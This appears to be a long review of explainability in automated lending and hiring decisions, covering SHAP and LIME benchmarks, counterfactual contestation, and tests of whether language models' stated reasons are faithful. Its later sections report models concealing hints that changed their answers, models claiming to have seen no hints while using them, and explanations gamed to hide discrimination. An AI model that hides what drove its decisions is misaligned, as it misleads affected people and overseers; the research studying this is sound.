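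The third method, Anchors, looks for a rule, called an anchor, that almost always leads to the same outcome among similar cases, such as "refuse if the loan runs for more than 31 months". A refused applicant might object that large savings should be enough for approval. If that principle is sound and covers the applicant, it proves the refusal wrong without the anchor. If it does not cover the applicant, the anchor can only show that the model is wrong about other people.

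These arguments also assume that common sense is right, but it is often wrong. For example, a lender can have a good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

### Evidence that supports a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision by the lender's own standards.

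The first is predictive multiplicity. Suppose a lender uses the same data and procedure to train 100 models that perform equally well, and 60 of them refuse an applicant while 40 approve. If refusal is epistemically correct, 40 models are wrong about this person, and if approval is correct, 60 are, so at least 40% are wrong either way. In general, the probability that a model from this procedure is wrong about the person is at least the smaller of the two shares, provided the person's data are correct.

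This is an average over the models that the procedure could have produced. It is not the probability that the actual refusal was wrong, and it does not show which of the two groups of models is right. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the lender cannot defend the refusal unless it has a good reason to prefer its own model. But the same reasoning would count against an approval, so the disagreement seems a better reason to review the file again than to approve the application automatically. Agreement among all 100 models would not prove much either, because they may share the same mistake. The paper recommends drawing the models at random, without regard to the applicant's data, so that lenders cannot select convenient ones.

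Incorrect data are a more direct reason to reverse a decision. If the applicant can prove that the lender used a wrong value, and the same model would approve the corrected application, the lender can defend its refusal only by questioning its own model. To make this argument, applicants need to see their data and test the corrected values in the model.

The third kind is evidence that was not in the model's inputs. If a program flags a student's essay for cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes, early drafts and a version history. The accusation may be epistemically correct given the features the program used, but incorrect once the school considers the new evidence.

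Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. In their proof, they count a wrongful approval and a wrongful refusal as equally bad, which fits only a threshold of 50%. For example, the bank with a threshold of 80% might have a group of applicants of whom 85% repay. If it approves them all, 15% of its decisions are wrong. If new evidence then divides the group into halves with repayment rates of 79% and 91%, the bank refuses the first half, and 44% of its decisions across the whole group are wrong.

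A weaker version of the theorem does hold. A threshold of 80% implies that a bad loan costs the bank four times as much as turning away a good customer. With costs in that ratio, more evidence lowers the average cost per applicant from 0.60 to 0.575. More evidence therefore serves the bank's aims on average, but it does not always reduce the number of people the bank wrongly refuses.

When a student presents new evidence, such as a version history, it is the student who has to explain why it matters. The model has no input for this evidence, so a person has to judge how much weight it deserves. An applicant may also object to the threshold or to discrimination in the data. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such ethical challenges aside because they take the lender's aims as given.

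They argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to much of this evidence. But neither of the CJEU's judgments on credit scores requires a lender to reveal how many equally good models would have approved the applicant.

### Letting people put questions to the model

Huang and Grote propose letting affected people query the model a limited number of times, so that they can choose which counterfactuals to test. This would make it harder for an organisation to disclose only harmless ones. Their proposal resembles the solution Bilodeau and colleagues reached for attributions, since a query gives the model's actual output and needs no baseline or approximation.

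Their main example is Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who was rejected for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. A notice that a doctorate would have got him the job might be true but would not help him contest the decision. He needed to know whether a better test result would have led to an interview. Even then, he would have had to show that his condition lowered his result and was irrelevant to the work. Reports from earlier jobs could help establish this.

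A few queries may not be enough to detect discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Testing race and sex separately would miss this. If each protected characteristic has two possible values, testing every other combination takes seven queries for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

People also need to know what to ask. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and a query shows that the prediction depends on his diet. A vegan diet can cause fatigue through a lack of iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The query helps him only if he or someone advising him knows enough medicine to see why the pattern doesn't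 fit his case.

Huang and Grote therefore suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge should help people choose their queries and interpret the answers. This would cost far more than an automatic explanation. The number of queries must also be limited to protect the model and other people's private information. The stricter the limit, the more likely an applicant is to run out of queries before finding an error. Huang and Grote would set the limit according to how much is at stake in the decision.

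## Tests of explanations on models with hundreds or thousands of inputs

The theorems in the previous section show that explanations can mislead, but not how often they do for the kinds of models lenders use. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested this on American credit records in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a joint project of Stanford researchers and FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation. They knew of no other public, independent evaluation of commercial explanation tools for consumer lending.

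### Four reasons for each refusal

The data covered just over 600,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 or 2012. The models predicted each applicant's probability of serious default within two years. Two simple models, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of features converted into a probability) and a small neural network, used 44 features. Two complex models, a larger neural network and a set of decision trees built with the XGBoost software, used 652. Four companies that sell explanation tools contributed six more models, one of which used 1,306.

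The researchers treated a predicted risk above 10% as a refusal and drew 3,000 people whom the XGBoost model refused. Each tool identified the four features that contributed most to each person's refusal, because adverse action notices rarely list more than four reasons. Five companies took part in this task, and the researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

Four of these nine tools picked the features with the largest positive SHAP values. The models predicted risk, so a positive value meant the feature raised the predicted risk. Two tools ranked features by the size of the SHAP value regardless of sign, so they could list a feature that had counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal. The other three used LIME.

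Nobody knows the correct four reasons for a decision by a model with 652 features, so the researchers devised two indirect tests. The nearest-neighbour test finds the person whose values on the four named features are closest to the refused applicant's. If those features account for the refusal, the model should usually refuse the neighbour too. The perturbation test changes the four features, in the applicant's favour where possible, and recalculates the risk. For comparison, the researchers also ran both tests with four randomly chosen features.

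In the table, a good explanation has a low share of approved neighbours and a high share of reversed refusals.

| How the tool chose the features | Complex models: neighbours approved | Complex models: refusals reversed | Logistic regression: neighbours approved | Logistic regression: refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
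| Random choice | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, LIME was barely better than choosing features at random, and changing the features it selected raised the predicted risk by one percentage point on average. It did much better on the logistic regression, where it beat SHAP in the perturbation test. LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs, and a logistic regression is already close to a weighted sum.

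The tools that ignored the sign of the SHAP values also performed poorly on complex models. The published averages imply that about 19% of their neighbours were approved, compared with 4% for the tools that used positive values. On the logistic regression, the sign-ignoring tools did well in the nearest-neighbour test, but changing the features that one of them identified raised the predicted risk by eight points.

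The commercial tools did no better overall than the open-source ones. The choice between SHAP and LIME, and between positive and absolute values, mattered more than whose software a lender used.

### Why correct reasons may not lead to approval

Changing the four features picked by the best tool reversed only 15% of the complex models' refusals. Some of the 3,000 applicants were far above the 10% threshold, and the researchers kept every change within the range found in the data. Changing four features can also have little effect when a model has many related ones. Suppose a model has twenty measures of card debt, such as balances in different months and the share of the limit in use, and each adds one point to an applicant's risk. Paying off the cards would change all twenty and lower the risk by 20 points, but changing only the four in the notice would lower it by four.

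The same example shows why the tools did so much better in the nearest-neighbour test. Someone who matches the applicant on four measures of card debt will probably resemble them on the other sixteen. The test therefore confirms that the four features point to the right kind of problem, but not that they caused the refusal by themselves. The perturbation test offers some evidence on this, because on the complex models, changing the features with the largest positive SHAP values always reduced the risk more than changing their closest correlates.

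Blattner and colleagues also asked the companies for changes that could win each applicant approval within a year, preferably no more than four.

| Model | Average number of changed features | Applicants approved after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% |

With one tool's changes, XGBoost approved 98% of applicants, but the tool changed an average of 235 features per person. The most successful tool for the large neural network changed 538 features, and the network still approved only 73% of applicants. These counts overstate how many actions a person would have to take, since paying off one card alters many features at once. But a tool that treats features separately cannot identify the few actions that would produce all those changes.

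Advice could also be unrealistic for the simpler model, a logistic regression. One tool found four changes per person that would get everyone approved, but about half of those changes were outside the range that people in the data had achieved in a year.

For about a third of applicants, the changes a company suggested for getting approved involved none of the four features it had named as reasons for the refusal. A notice can therefore satisfy the duty to give reasons without giving the applicant useful advice.

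### Grouping related features

A lender has to turn features into reasons that an applicant can understand. If the model has separate features for mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, the notice might combine them as "late mortgage payments". Without such grouping, three of the four reasons could describe the same problem, and the notice could leave out other problems. But very broad groups may not be as specific as US law requires.

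Grouping features also affects how much tools appear to agree. When two tools that used the largest positive SHAP values explained the same refusal by a complex model, they shared an average of 1.8 of their four features, while two LIME tools shared only 0.3. The researchers then counted features in the same group as the same reason.

| Grouping | Shared reasons out of four, positive SHAP tools |
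|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| 56 groups, by content and type of loan | 2.1 |
| 14 groups, by content | 2.3 |
| 4 groups, by type of loan | 3.1 |

Blattner and colleagues conclude that either grouping or allowing for correlations removes much of the disagreement between the best tools, but their figures for grouping support a weaker claim. The tools still differed on nearly two of the four reasons when there were 14 or 56 groups. With only four groups, two tools will often agree by chance.

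The researchers could not test the final wording of notices because the credit bureau required them to hide many feature names from the companies. They also spent less time refining their models than a lender would, and the credit records date from 2009 to 2017. The most important limit is that the correct reasons are not known, so the tests can show only that one tool's reasons are better than another's or better than random ones.

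### Benchmarks with a built-in answer

When the correct explanation is unknown, researchers can instead test methods on data generated from a known formula. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, generated three such data sets, each with 20 features, of which only five or six affected the outcome. Katakam trained a neural network on each data set and compared several methods' attributions with those calculated from the formula. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's attributions and the formula's, which is 1 if they put the features in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

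| Method | Weighted sum | Nonlinear formula | Formula with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method, which adjusts the gradient to emphasise directions in which the model's output varies consistently across the training data. Katakam works at Credit Karma, a personal finance company.

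As in the FinRegLab study, LIME did well on a weighted sum and poorly on anything more complicated. SHAP did better, but on the data with interactions it gave half of its total attribution to features that had no role in the formula.

That result may make SHAP look worse than it was. On the two harder data sets, the networks classified every training example correctly but only about 85% of new ones, so they had probably memorised some of the random noise. Such a network may use the irrelevant features, and a faithful explanation would then mention them. The benchmark, however, measures how well a method recovers the formula behind the data, which can differ from what the network learned. Katakam also calculated the correct attributions for these two data sets from the slope of the formula at each point, which favours methods based on gradients, such as AGOP-IxG. All three data sets had only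 20 features, fewer than even the simple credit models.

### Disagreement between methods and between models

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who explain models as part of their jobs. Of these, 21 said they had often seen different methods give different explanations. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal disagree about whether bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

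The researchers measured the disagreements described in these complaints. Suppose one method ranks income first, debt second and age third, while another ranks income first, age second and debt third. Both methods name the same three features, so their feature agreement is 100%. Only income has the same position in both rankings, so their rank agreement is one third. The researchers compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and found more disagreement on credit data with 20 features than on criminal justice data with seven. On news articles, where each word is a feature, rank agreement was below 10% for most pairs of methods.

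When the researchers asked practitioners how they dealt with such conflicts, 86% of the answers were either arbitrary rules, such as preferring a favourite method, or admissions that they did not know.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the earlier loan example, income has a gradient of 1 and a Shapley value of 0, and both are correct because they measure different things. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. A lender would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can also agree on a misleading answer.

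The reasons can also change when a lender keeps the explanation method but replaces the model. When tools in the FinRegLab study used the largest positive SHAP values, only 30% of the features they identified were the same for XGBoost and the large neural network. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) studied this by training four tree-based models and one logistic regression on each of 24 data sets. It compared only cases in which all five models predicted the same outcome.

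In 35% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' SHAP values was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression. On data with more than 50 features, the average between a tree model and the logistic regression fell to 0.29. In one example, two models both rated a defendant as high-risk, but the main reason was previous convictions for one model and age for the other.

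Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model, because a logistic regression cannot represent interactions that decision trees can. In a further experiment, XGBoost models trained with different random seeds had identical explanations, but this is weak support because they were probably copies of the same model. XGBoost makes no random choices at its default settings. The two types of model also differed slightly in accuracy, with the logistic regressions right in 79% of cases on average and the tree models in about 82%.

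The paper proposes a reliability score for each case, which is the average rank correlation across all pairs of models:

R(x) = [2 / (k(k − 1))] × Σ ρᵢⱼ

Here *k* is the number of models, ρᵢⱼ is the rank correlation between the attributions of models *i* and *j* for person *x*, and the sum covers each pair once. If three models have pairwise correlations of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the score is 0.5. To check the score, Thackshanaramana calculated it from four models and compared their explanations with a fifth model's. The fifth model's explanation agreed in 89% of cases with a score above 0.7, but in only 34% of those below 0.5. Thackshanaramana calls the score a heuristic without formal guarantees, and its thresholds may not suit other data.

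A low score means that the reasons depend heavily on which model the lender chose, though the explanation may still accurately describe the model that refused the applicant. The score could therefore help a lender decide which cases to send to a human reviewer, as Thackshanaramana suggests.

### When the explainer has an interest in the result

A lender that expects a complaint has a reason to choose the most convenient explanation, or even to build a model that produces one. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a discriminatory model can have explanations that look harmless. LIME and SHAP query a model with many unrealistic records, so a dishonest provider can make the model behave fairly on those records while it discriminates against real applicants.

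Researchers have had some success in detecting manipulated explanations. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack and tested AXE, a measure of explanation quality. AXE always rated the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. However, this test covered only one known attack, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that no detection method can rule out such deception in general.

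A provider may not need to tamper with anything to influence an explanation. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out that the provider can choose the explanation method, its settings, the comparison group and the model itself, and can defend each choice as reasonable. For a typical complex model trained on German credit data with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a model made of decision trees also worked for a logistic regression.

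They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a company looking for faults in its own model, from adversarial ones, such as a refused applicant challenging a bank. Several explanations can help in a cooperative setting, but in an adversarial one the bank can pick whichever is hardest to challenge.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly. Checking whether an explanation matches the model requires submitting cases and seeing the results, and an examiner who can do that can test for discrimination without the explanation. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) adds that publishing a model's predictions is not enough protection if auditors still rely on explanations instead of inspecting the model.

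This is a strong argument about regulators, but it helps applicants less, because they usually cannot query the model and have only the bank's explanation. The FinRegLab results also show that some of a bank's options are more defensible than others. A regulator could require explanations to pass the nearest-neighbour and perturbation tests, which would have exposed LIME's weakness on complex models. FinRegLab suggests in its policy overview, *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), that regulators start by defining what makes an explanation tool trustworthy. Such rules would narrow the bank's choice but not remove it, since changing the comparison group alone can change the leading reason, as Sudjianto and Burakov found.

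### The case for simpler models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that organisations should use inherently interpretable models rather than try to explain complex ones. If a separate explanation matched a complex model perfectly, she reasoned, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. With an interpretable model, such as a short table of points, the calculation itself is the explanation. Rudin also disputed the assumption that interpretable models are much less accurate, at least for well-prepared data with meaningful features.

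Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this. They see banning complex models as the only option for anyone unwilling to leave the bank any discretion.

Blattner and colleagues caution against using their results to argue against complex models. A model with few features is easier to explain partly because it leaves out many of the ways a person could become a safer borrower. FinRegLab adds that more accurate models could help lenders extend credit to millions of people whom traditional models assess poorly, and who are disproportionately Black, Hispanic or on low incomes.

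In this study, the logistic regression was less accurate than XGBoost, the better of the two complex models. The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen person who repaid. The AUC was 0.820 for the logistic regression and 0.871 for XGBoost, so the logistic regression put 18% of such pairs in the wrong order and XGBoost 13%. Those errors affect applicants as well as lenders, because lenders refuse people who would have repaid and make loans that borrowers cannot afford.

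The simple models were also no more durable than the complex ones. On data from a later period, the AUC fell by 0.017 for the simple models and 0.014 for the complex ones.

But one company's simpler model performed better than the logistic regression. It used only 20 features and a method designed to be easier to interpret. The published results do not match scores to companies, but all six company models had an AUC between 0.844 and 0.871. The 20-feature model was therefore at most 0.027 below XGBoost, about half the logistic regression's shortfall. Its method is proprietary, so outsiders cannot judge how interpretable it is. Still, a lender that defends a complex model by comparing it with a standard logistic regression may be overstating how much performance a simpler model would lose.

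## Tests of the reasons language models give for their own decisions

When a language model processes a whole application, CV or essay, the same fact can appear in many wordings, and the writer's tone may also affect the result. SHAP and similar methods therefore have no obvious list of inputs to divide the result among, but the model can generate a fluent explanation of its own decision.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out that the reasons a language model gives can be plausible, meaning that people find them convincing, without being faithful. Faithfulness is another word for fidelity. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. It is incomplete if it omits something that influenced the decision, and unsound if it cites something that did not. For example,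 if a model lowers an essay's mark because of spelling mistakes but comments only on the argument, the comment is incomplete. It is also unsound if the argument had no effect on the mark.

### Changing one fact

The main test of faithfulness needs no access to a model's internal workings. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, illustrate it with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, choosing between two candidates for a nursing job. Candidate A was 54, intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was 26, enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. The test has four steps:

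1. Ask the model for a choice and its reasons many times, because its answers vary. Here the researchers asked 100 times.
2. Change one fact and leave everything else the same. They swapped the candidates' genders.
3. Ask again and compare the choices.
4. Count how often the explanations cite the changed fact.

| | A is a man, B is a woman | A is a woman, B is a man |
|---|---|---|
| Model chose A | 26% | 70% |
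| Explanations cited traits or skills | 85% | 83% |
| Explanations cited age | 62% | 72% |
| Explanations cited gender | 0% | 0% |

One explanation cited the younger woman's problem-solving skills as the reason for favouring her. After the swap, another cited the experience that the older woman's age suggested as the reason for favouring her instead. Either explanation would sound reasonable to a rejected candidate who hadn't seen the other.

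The explanations were incomplete, because swapping the genders changed the choice and no explanation mentioned gender. Age and skills may also have influenced the choice, and the researchers would have to vary them to find out. An explanation that passes the test for gender may still omit an influence that nobody tested. The percentages describe many answers, so they cannot prove that gender decided one particular rejection. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests do not suit language models' explanations, partly because the same input can produce different decisions and different reasons.

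Matton and colleagues turned the test into a score by repeating it for every fact in a case. They measured how much changing each fact shifted the model's answers and how often the explanations cited that fact. The score is the correlation between the two, so it is high when the explanations mostly cite the facts with the largest effects.

On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the ranking of the models is not reliable. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but its explanations never mentioned it and always cited her vital signs, which had about a fifth of the effect.

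The influence that an explanation omits is not always a prejudice. GPT-4o declined to choose when asked which of two men, one rich and one low-income, was incompetent, and it cited the ambiguous evidence. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, it often chose one of them, although the evidence was just as ambiguous. The mention of wealth had probably triggered caution learned in safety training, but the model's explanations left this out.

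Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between short profiles of films and people, then to name what a rejected profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was in the profile. When a fact was missing, Rastogi added a sentence that supplied it and asked again. In one of three experiments, this changed the model's choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence to the same profile did, but the other two did not confirm the result.

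### Hints that change the answer

Matton and colleagues took their social bias questions from one of the first studies of this problem, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). Turpin and colleagues wrote ambiguous questions about two people and added weak evidence, such as what each person was doing. Models used this evidence to justify stereotyped choices without mentioning the stereotype. In other tests, they added text suggesting a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards the suggested one, but their reasoning did not mention the suggestion.

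In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied this idea to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They compared a model's answers to a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user likes option B. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. The models often used hints without mentioning them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints while using them.

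Luo and colleagues repeated the test on two small open models released in 2026. After correcting for answers that changed by chance, they found that Qwen3.5-9B mentioned the hint in 22.5% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and Gemma-4-12B did so in 12%.

Whether people can detect an influence can also depend on which text they see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open reasoning model. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared in the model's intermediate reasoning but not in its final answer. Someone who read only the final answer would have learned of the hint in about a third of cases. The intermediate reasoning is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it can mention the hint without stating that the hint changed the answer.

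*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This seems possible if, for example, the hint leads the model to a good argument, which then determines the answer. Omitting the hint would then make the explanation incomplete but not false.

### Loans, jobs and university places

Researchers who test only for gender or race may miss other influences. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for them. One language model read sample applications and proposed factors that might matter. For each factor, the software produced two versions of each application, differing in that factor, and the model under test decided on both. The researchers counted a factor as a hidden influence if it changed the approval rate by more than chance would explain and the model's reasoning cited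 it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

Researchers tested seven models on 1,336 CVs, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. In its reasoning, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejected application and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approved one. Across all the loan applications, belonging to a minority religion raised the model's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion changed its decision.

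Some hidden influences were not demographic. Two Gemma models approved more loans when the application had a formal tone or suggested good English. All the hidden gender effects favoured women, and all the hidden race effects favoured minorities, although the rewriting may have introduced other differences that affected the direction of these effects. Arcuschin and colleagues also point out that an unmentioned factor may be legitimate.

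A model can do well on this test and still treat applicants differently. Grok 4.1 Fast had few hidden influences, partly because it discussed applicants' demographics openly. The method can also miss influences. When the researchers planted biases in a model and told it to keep them secret, the method found 85% of them.

Results for newer models are more encouraging. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, on 210 CVs for 14 jobs. Changing names associated with race, ethnicity or caste had little or no effect. The study used different models from Arcuschin and colleagues, and because it used far fewer CVs, it could more easily miss an effect of a few percentage points. Roy and colleagues caution that a model's reasons may not reflect its internal computation, even if they agree with its decision and the CV.

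Luo and colleagues propose changing the decision to fit the explanation. A second model deletes every fact that the explanation did not credit, and the first model decides again. In the nursing example, the first model would make its second decision without the candidates' genders. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, this raised the correlation between influence and mention from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. But the second model may overlook traces of gender, such as a first name or a women's college. It could also delete a relevant qualification that the explanation omitted.

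*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) takes the opposite approach by changing the explanations. Its training method rewards a model for mentioning an added fact only if that fact changes the decision.

### Predicting the model's other decisions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that hint tests become less informative as models get better at ignoring hints. Their alternative is based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will decide in similar cases. Five other language models made such predictions, with and without the explanation. The researchers then calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

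gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30%. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, employees leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained useful information.

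However, much of that information was not specific to the model. When the researchers replaced the model's explanation with one from an unrelated but capable model that had given the same answer, the average gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. The smallest models misled the predictors most often, but size and faithfulness were not clearly linked among the commercial models.

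### Counterfactuals stated by the model

An applicant can also ask a language model what would have changed its decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checked such answers on three small data sets about incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each case had only two to four features, so the researchers could run every combination through the model and find the smallest change that would alter its prediction.

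The researchers tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. When they asked only for a change that would alter the prediction, 97% of the answers on the income data worked, but the changes were usually much larger than necessary. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 described the largest house in the data 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, only 36% of the answers on the income data worked. Across all the data sets, models found the exact smallest change in 15% of cases when asked for it and 3% when not.

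The applicant in the invented loan example needs an income of 50. The equivalent mistakes would be to recommend 500, which would be enough but is too far above 50 to be useful, or 45, which would lead to another refusal. In a check on one model, 91% of the failed answers still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question, so random variation does not explain the failures.

These models are now old. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, cites later work by Kalyvas and colleagues in which larger models made fewer such errors. Before sending advice, a lender can also run the application through the model with the suggested changes to check that they would reverse the decision.

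### Explaining another system's decision

When a language model is used only to explain a decision that another system made, researchers can compare its explanation with known reasons. In an example from *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a credit model gave a borrower a 94% probability of default on a loan equal to a year's income. A language model given the feature attributions wrote an explanation that omitted the size of the loan, which had by far the largest effect. It also wrote that the borrower's age, income and purpose for the loan raised the risk, although all three lowered it according to the attributions.

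Arunkumar V tested current models more systematically, using rules for food aid, public housing, student aid and access to computer systems. In one case, a family had too many assets for public housing and also owned a suitable home. Gemma-4-12B cited only the assets. That reason was correct, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

The study tested whether changing the facts cited in an explanation could reverse the decision. For refusals with several reasons, 92% to 99% of explanations from the strongest models passed this test, compared with 23% to 70% for small open models. The strongest models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 models. Their average fell to 84% when a refusal had four or more independent reasons. Asking for every applicable rule helped all the weaker models.

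These figures are upper limits, because an explanation can cite the right facts and still recommend the wrong change. The model could also read the rules in this task, so the figures show that newer models explain written rules better, but not that they describe their own decisions more faithfully.

### Legal experts and extracted passages

Some text models output only a category and cannot state reasons. Researchers can extract the passages, called rationales, that most affected the output. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) does this for a model that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation.

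The researchers compared two extraction methods, MaRC and ISR. One measure of faithfulness was whether the extracted passages alone were enough to preserve the model's confidence in its prediction. MaRC scored 0.61, ISR 0.28 and randomly chosen text 0.25. Another measure was how far confidence fell when they removed the passages. MaRC scored 0.78, ISR 0.62 and random text 0.45.

A legal expert then read the passages from ten cases without seeing the rest of the text, and judged whether the passages supported a finding of violation and whether they were sufficient to reach one. ISR's passages failed both tests in nine cases and MaRC's in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". A second expert, working independently, selected whole paragraphs or long continuous extracts.

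The sample is small, with ten cases and one expert's judgments. The disagreement may have arisen because the extraction methods misrepresented the model or because the model relied on fragments with no legal meaning. MaRC's high scores suggest the second explanation, but a further test ranked ISR above MaRC, so the measures are inconclusive. If the model did rely on such fragments, a faithful explanation would give the person affected good grounds to object to the model's use.

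## Experiments on people who use explanations to judge a decision

An accurate explanation protects an applicant only if someone who reads it can tell when the model is wrong. To test whether people can do this, researchers give participants cases with known answers. Some judge the cases alone, some see a model's advice, and some see the advice with an explanation. Some of the advice is wrong, either because the researchers chose cases the model gets wrong or because they made up the advice themselves.

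### Measuring reliance

Participants show appropriate reliance if they follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Average accuracy can hide a failure to do this. Suppose two groups review the same 100 loan decisions, of which the model got 80 right and 20 wrong.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 68 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 78 of 100 |
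| Advice with an explanation | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78 of 100 |

The explanation makes the advice more convincing whether or not the advice is right. Both groups are right 78% of the time, but the second group accepts 14 of the model's 20 mistakes, while the first accepts 10. If those mistakes are refusals, four more people are wrongly refused a loan. Someone who accepted all the advice without reading it would be right 80% of the time, more often than either group.

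When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If a loan officer puts an applicant's risk of default at 20%, sees a model's estimate of 60% and settles on 30%, the officer has moved 10 of the 40 points toward the model's estimate, so the weight on the advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means the officer adopted it. The measure shows how much people rely on advice but not whether they should.

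### Explanations make advice more convincing

Many early experiments found that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the models in these experiments were much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people follow the model would have helped. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the model's help. The model alone was right 87% of the time.

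Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Every participant who received advice also saw the model's confidence in it. Some also saw highlights on the words that LIME identified as most important, or a short written argument for the answer to a logic question.

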